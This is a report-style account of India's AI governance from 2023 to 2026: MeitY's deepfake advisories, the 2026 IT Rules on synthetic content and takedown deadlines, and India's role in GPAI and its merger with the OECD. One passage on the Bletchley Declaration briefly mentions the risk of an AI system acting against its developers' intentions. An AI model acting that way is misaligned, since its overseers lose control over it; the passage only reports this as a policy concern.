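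MeitY's language was inconsistent. In another answer to Parliament, MeitY (2024) wrote that it had "reminded" platforms of their obligations, and in the next paragraph that it had "directed" them to comply. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) later reported that no rule had made safe harbour depend on obeying the ministry's directions, so platforms could contest or delay acting on an advisory without consequence. Many complied anyway, which the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva (2026) describes as risk management. JSA (2026) calls the advisories "reputational pressure". A company that needs the ministry's goodwill on other matters has reasons to follow an advisory even though no court would enforce it.

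### The risk of removing too much

The civil-liberties objection is that the advisories encourage platforms to delete lawful content. A platform that leaves up an unlawful deepfake may lose its safe harbour, but it normally faces no penalty for deleting a lawful parody. With a day to decide and thousands of complaints, it will tend to delete. The problem is worse for "misinformation" than for "impersonation", because a moderator can often check whether a video shows a real person but may be unable to tell whether a political claim is false. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 addition to the misinformation clause that would have let a government unit flag false statements about the government's own business, partly because the wording was too vague.

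In 2023, the government held that existing rules already prohibited harmful deepfakes and that platforms only had to enforce them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the advisories banned something new, but it does not address the complaint about incentives. That complaint applies equally to old and new rules, and it is stronger when a ministry presses companies to reach "100% compliance". In its December release, quoted by Business Standard, MeitY said it would monitor compliance over the coming weeks and follow up with amendments to the rules or the law.

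Later figures make the concern more credible. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The government says most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after a wave of protests in May 2026 was political. Meta's total covers all restricted content, so it doesn't show how many deepfakes or parodies the company removed.

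### Permission for untested AI (March 2024)

MeitY went much further on 1 March 2024. In its advisory *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), it told all intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model. They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, prevent bias and threats to elections, and report back within fifteen days. The advisory followed a dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini. Chandrasekhar had said that Gemini's answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist broke the IT Rules.

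In the same letter, MeitY addressed, at least on paper, one of the gaps in its December advisory, which it attached as an annex. Intermediaries whose software could produce deepfakes were to label the output or embed permanent metadata that could identify the software, the user or the first creator.

The permission requirement had no clear basis in the Information Technology Act, which does not set up a licensing system for software. MeitY also did not explain how to apply for permission or what made a model unreliable. Every large language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have covered all of them. After start-ups protested, Chandrasekhar said the requirement was aimed at large platforms, although the letter was addressed to all platforms. On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter with a new advisory that no longer required permission or a report but still required labels.

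### The Delhi High Court and the road to binding rules

Some people went to court rather than wait for the ministry. In September 2023, before the Mandanna video, the actor Anil Kapoor obtained an order from the Delhi High Court against the unauthorised use of his image and voice, including through AI. Such an order is stronger than an advisory, but it protects only the person who obtains it, and going to court costs money.

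Two other petitions in the same court asked for general regulation. The lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla filed one in late 2023, and the television journalist Rajat Sharma filed the other in 2024, which also sought to block apps for making deepfakes. In November 2024 MeitY told the court that it had formed a committee on the subject, and the judges asked the committee to consult those affected and report within three months.

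In October 2025, MeitY published draft rules on AI-generated content. It also amended rule 3(1)(d) to limit which officials could demand removals and to require them to give reasons. Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) presents the change as a safeguard.

MeitY issued the final rules on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026, more than two years after Vaishnaw had promised regulation within weeks, and they took effect on 20 February. They fill most of the gaps in the December advisory. The rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual content created or altered with a computer so that it appears real, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026). This definition would cover the Mandanna video but not real footage of a lookalike. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment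 Rules 2026* (2026) explains that MeitY narrowed its draft to exclude routine and good-faith editing, and required the largest platforms to verify content by technical means.

Intermediaries must label permitted AI-generated content, attach traceable metadata and use technical measures against unlawful content. These duties apply to only some makers of AI tools. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A developer that publishes a model for people to run on their own computers may well fall outside the rules.

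The ministry also sharply shortened the deadlines. The table below is based on MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules* (2026), and, for the last row, on The Tribune's *Flagged AI content must go within 3 hrs* (2026).

| What starts the clock | Deadline in 2023 | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint by the person shown about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
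| Most other complaints about prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to orders from courts and the government, as ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) makes clear. The Tribune's headline wrongly suggests that it covers anything a user flags. If the platform obeyed, the teacher in Pune would now have the video taken down by eleven on Monday morning. But two hours gives a moderator little time to check whether she is the person in the video, or whether it is satire.

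The 2026 rules also show how far the December advisory had exceeded the law. Platforms must now remind users of the consequences of breaking their terms at least once every three months, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Even after two years of concern about deepfakes, MeitY did not require the reminder at every login that the advisory had called for.

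### The attempt to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed to settle the dispute over the legal force of its advisories. Under draft rule 3(4), an intermediary would have to comply with the ministry's written advisories, clarifications, guidelines and similar documents to keep its safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the Information Technology Act and the IT Rules.

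The proposal implies that the 2023 advisories were not binding in themselves. The draft rule would make it harder for a platform to ignore an advisory like December's. The ministry could argue that requiring a reminder at every login is consistent with a rule that sets only a minimum frequency. A requirement to get permission for untested AI models would be harder to defend, and JSA expects that companies could challenge such overreach in a High Court.

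The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the draft would give MeitY a sweeping power to issue binding instruments, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, argued in its *GNI Statement on India’s Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) that platforms would treat administrative preferences like lawful orders and remove too much. The requirement to state a legal basis would help a company that wanted to challenge one of these instruments, but it would do less for a user whose post the company had deleted to avoid a dispute.

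MeitY had not brought the rule into force by 22 August, when an official said the ministry might issue it separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It does not appear to have done so since. In November, SFLC.in (2026) noted, citing the Indian Express, that the ministry had begun to discuss whether platforms should keep their safe harbour. Deepfakes are also a focus of the ministry's delayed consultation on an AI law.

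The ministry still uses advisories. In early December 2026 it asked platforms to show users the government notices that led to the removal of their posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The request does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which is a separate power.

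## India's role in the Global Partnership on AI and the New Delhi declaration (December 2023)

MeitY hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December 2023, between its two deepfake advisories. Ministers adopted a declaration there on 13 December. It had no legal force, but it recorded India's aims as incoming chair, which were to widen access to computing power and data and to bring more low- and middle-income countries into the partnership.

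### How GPAI worked

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States stayed out at first and joined in 2020, partly to create a coalition that would isolate China, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), an analysis from the American think tank Brookings. Fourteen countries, including India, and the European Union founded GPAI in June 2020. By December 2023 it had 29 members, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. China was not a member, and Senegal was the only African country.

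Ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council, and officials met three times a year as the Executive Council. A proposal needed a two-thirds majority if any member objected to it. Outside experts, who served as individuals rather than for their governments, carried out projects in working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Government-funded centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

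Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership created no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI was to focus on putting AI principles into practice rather than writing "high-level AI norms or policy", and it could not work on national defence. It therefore fell well short of the global AI agency that TRAI had called for in July.

### Who held the chair in 2023

Three members led GPAI at any time: an Incoming Support Chair, a Lead Chair and an Outgoing Support Chair, each for a year. In November 2022 India won the election for the incoming post with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes. Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists India as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025. Japan was Lead Chair for 2023, as ministers confirmed in the GPAI (2022) declaration from Tokyo.

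Many accounts nevertheless say that India chaired GPAI in 2023. TRAI made this mistake in its July recommendations, and *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) placed the December summit "under India's presidency". MeitY probably started the confusion when it announced in November 2022 that India would take the chair "for 2022-23" (*India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23*, Outlook Business, 2022). But the ministry's information also named Japan as Lead Council Chair and India as Incoming Council Chair (*India to assume the chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, Business Today, 2022).

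The Lead Chair normally hosts the GPAI summit, but the incoming chair had begun to do so instead. Japan hosted in 2022 while France led, and India hosted in 2023 while Japan led. GPAI's work in 2023 therefore belongs mostly to Japan's year as Lead Chair, and India's record as chair has to be judged on 2024.

### What the ministers agreed to

None of the fourteen numbered paragraphs in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) is enforceable, so the verbs the governments chose are the best guide to how much they were willing to commit to.

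The members mostly committed to things they were already doing. In paragraph 2 they reaffirmed the OECD's AI principles, the same five that TRAI had used as the rows of its risk matrix. In paragraph 3 they committed to keep advancing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in their own jurisdictions, including through regulations, policies and standards "as appropriate". India could agree to this paragraph without changing anything, even though it had no AI law.

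Two other commitments concerned GPAI itself. In paragraph 13, ministers reaffirmed that they would strengthen its "independent and unique identity" and committed to making it a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. They also supported more work with the OECD, the G7, the G20 and UN bodies to avoid duplicating those bodies' work. In paragraph 14, they reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership, with a focus on low and middle-income countries, but set no target or date for admitting any.

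The declaration used weaker wording for India's own plan, in paragraph 7. Ministers supported "the intention of India" to promote what India called collaborative AI, by backing projects that would give members equitable access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. A university in Senegal, for example, might have trained a crop-disease model on French processors with photographs from Indian farms. But no member promised processors, datasets or money. The plan also covered access only "among GPAI Members", which excluded nearly all of Africa.

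In paragraph 8, ministers also supported the broader aim of developing the skills, infrastructure, policies and risk management that countries need to use AI well, "including among low and middle-income countries". The paragraph did not assign this work to anyone.

Paragraph 9 made sustainable agriculture a new thematic priority, which had more practical effect than the word "embrace" suggests. Under GPAI's terms of reference, the Incoming Support Chair proposed the next year's themes for the expert groups, and the Ministerial Council approved them. India therefore probably proposed agriculture, and the ministers could put it on the experts' agenda.

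In paragraph 6, ministers did no more than recognise that AI could bring growth and jobs and acknowledge a need to reduce its risks. Their examples of risks were misinformation and disinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. Misinformation and disinformation covers the deepfakes that Modi had warned about in November, though the text does not mention deepfakes by name.

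### The minister's account

Chandrasekhar presented the declaration to the press before its text was public, as Jain noted. Reporters had to rely on his description, which was more ambitious than the document.

Chandrasekhar said the declaration promised to put GPAI "at the front and centre" of shaping AI, and that members had agreed it would play a central role in governance, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The text comes close to this, referring to GPAI's "key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance". But ministers had not changed the terms of reference, which steered GPAI away from making policy. Chandrasekhar also spoke of joint applications in healthcare and agriculture. The declaration has a paragraph on agriculture but does not mention healthcare.

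Chandrasekhar's account differs most from the declaration on poorer countries. He said GPAI would make AI platforms and their benefits available to everyone, including people in the global South. The declaration supports developing skills and infrastructure in poorer countries and commits GPAI to seeking more of them as members, but it includes no commitment to give them access to AI platforms.

Jain also reported two plans that are not in the declaration. Senegal would join GPAI's steering committee, and a smaller group of members would work out broad principles for regulating AI, perhaps followed by a mid-term meeting. A June 2024 list of the governments on the committee does not include Senegal. A smaller group began work in January and ministers met again in July, but both the group and the meeting dealt mainly with who should run GPAI.

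### The risks that GPAI left out

India joined two other international texts on AI in the autumn of 2023, and they differ noticeably in the dangers they name.

India chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2023. The leaders' declaration from September (G20, 2023) has a short section on using AI "Responsibly for Good and for All". It lists issues that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. These are mostly qualities that AI should have, and the section doesn't describe any specific way AI might cause harm. The main commitment, to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI", was easy to meet. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gave both India and China full marks for it.

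*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted in Britain in November, is much more specific. Its signatories, again including India and China, wanted developers of the most capable systems to monitor harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". "Issues of control" refers to the risk that a system might act against its developers' intentions. Chambers reported that the signatories also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

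GPAI's list, adopted six weeks after the Bletchley Declaration, is more concrete than the G20's on jobs and disinformation. But it leaves out the gravest dangers, catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which were Bletchley's main concerns. Ministers acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration in paragraph 12 as a step towards trustworthy AI, so this does not mean that India had changed its mind. The omission may reflect GPAI's focus on applied projects or a wish to leave extreme risks to the new series of safety summits.

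GPAI's ministers partly corrected this in their next declaration, in July 2024, which put safety, security and "potential malicious uses" first on the list but still left out loss of control.

### The agreement with the OECD

When ministers affirmed GPAI's independence in December 2023, its agreement with the OECD was about to expire. Members had spent part of the year trying to negotiate a new agreement but failed, according to the GPAI (2024) concept note of 26 June. They extended the old one for six months, to 30 June 2024, and the councils welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

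Eighteen members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May. It offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or combine with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name. The council chose the second on 7 March. Ministers then had until 28 June to object in writing, and silence counted as approval.

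GPAI announced the result in New Delhi on 3 July, at a meeting chaired by Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, according to the Indian government's release, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (Press Information Bureau, 2024). The new "integrated partnership" included all 44 OECD and GPAI member countries (OECD, 2024).

The case that this rescued GPAI rests partly on how badly the old structure had worked. Brookings argued that the centres in Montreal and Paris controlled the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. Governments also found it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. Contributions were small or voluntary, staff left often, and the experts expected to recommend policy while several governments wanted only practical tools. GPAI produced few useful results, and the OECD's expert network filled the gap with products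 such as a definition of AI and a way of classifying AI systems.

The merger gave GPAI a share of the OECD's core budget and a route into its policy work. India also stood to gain, because it would have an equal say in the partnership's work programme, budget and admissions despite not being an OECD member. Countries outside the OECD would pay an annual fee of 20,000 euros, compared with 54,000 for GPAI members before the merger, and nationals of those non-OECD countries would become eligible for jobs in the secretariat.

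The argument that the merger ended GPAI is based on the same concept note. The partnership would follow the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, its staff would work for the OECD, and its budget would ultimately become part of the OECD's. Before the merger, every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD", but approved work would now appear with both logos on a page hosted by the OECD. The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) stated that GPAI "has merged with" the OECD.

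The merger also reduced the share of members that were countries India wanted to speak for. Six of GPAI's 28 member countries had been outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), and those six were now among 44. Decisions would require consensus, so any member country, including India, could veto new members.

In their July 2024 declaration, GPAI ministers recalled that in 2023 they had "stated our dedication" to an independent identity (GPAI, 2024). They reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership but did not repeat the dedication to independence.

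GPAI ended as a separate organisation in July 2024, but its name, expert centres and members' seats survived inside the OECD. This may well have been the best result available, given that the hosting arrangement had only weeks left when the Executive Council approved the plan. India deserves some credit for getting every member to agree in time, but Indian officials claimed much more. The agreement gave GPAI no power to regulate anything, yet Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), which cited government insiders, presented it as a step towards making GPAI the global AI regulator, with 65 member countries by the following February.

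### What followed, to 2026

There is little sign that India's plan for shared computing and data progressed. It does not appear in the July 2024 declaration. In the GPAI (2024) declaration from Belgrade that December, ministers commended India's leadership and listed unequal access to infrastructure and data among the topics for further analysis. By February 2026 GPAI was working on live data about countries' computing capacity, which could show which members lack processors but would not provide them.

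Agriculture lasted better, as ministers kept it on the list in Belgrade. In the GPAI (2026) summary of their meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the co-chairs named AI's effect on farming as one of GPAI's key projects. The OECD had scheduled an event with the Dutch government on AI in food systems for the same day.

Ministers confirmed at Belgrade that the body's official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". Serbia and Slovakia led it in 2025. India did not serve its expected year as Outgoing Chair because the new structure had no such post. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no ministerial declaration after Belgrade. The February 2026 meeting, which MeitY hosted and Korea and Singapore co-chaired, produced only the co-chairs' summary.

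GPAI remains active as part of the OECD. It has 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD still publishes new research under the GPAI name, including *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a September study of how organisations use AI systems that can act on their own. But the promise to recruit low and middle-income countries has produced little. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich, have joined since the merger, and Senegal is still the only African member.

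India presented the same themes to a larger audience at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where governments adopted a separate declaration on sharing the benefits of AI equitably. By 25 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, according to Chronicle India's *Three More Nations Join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
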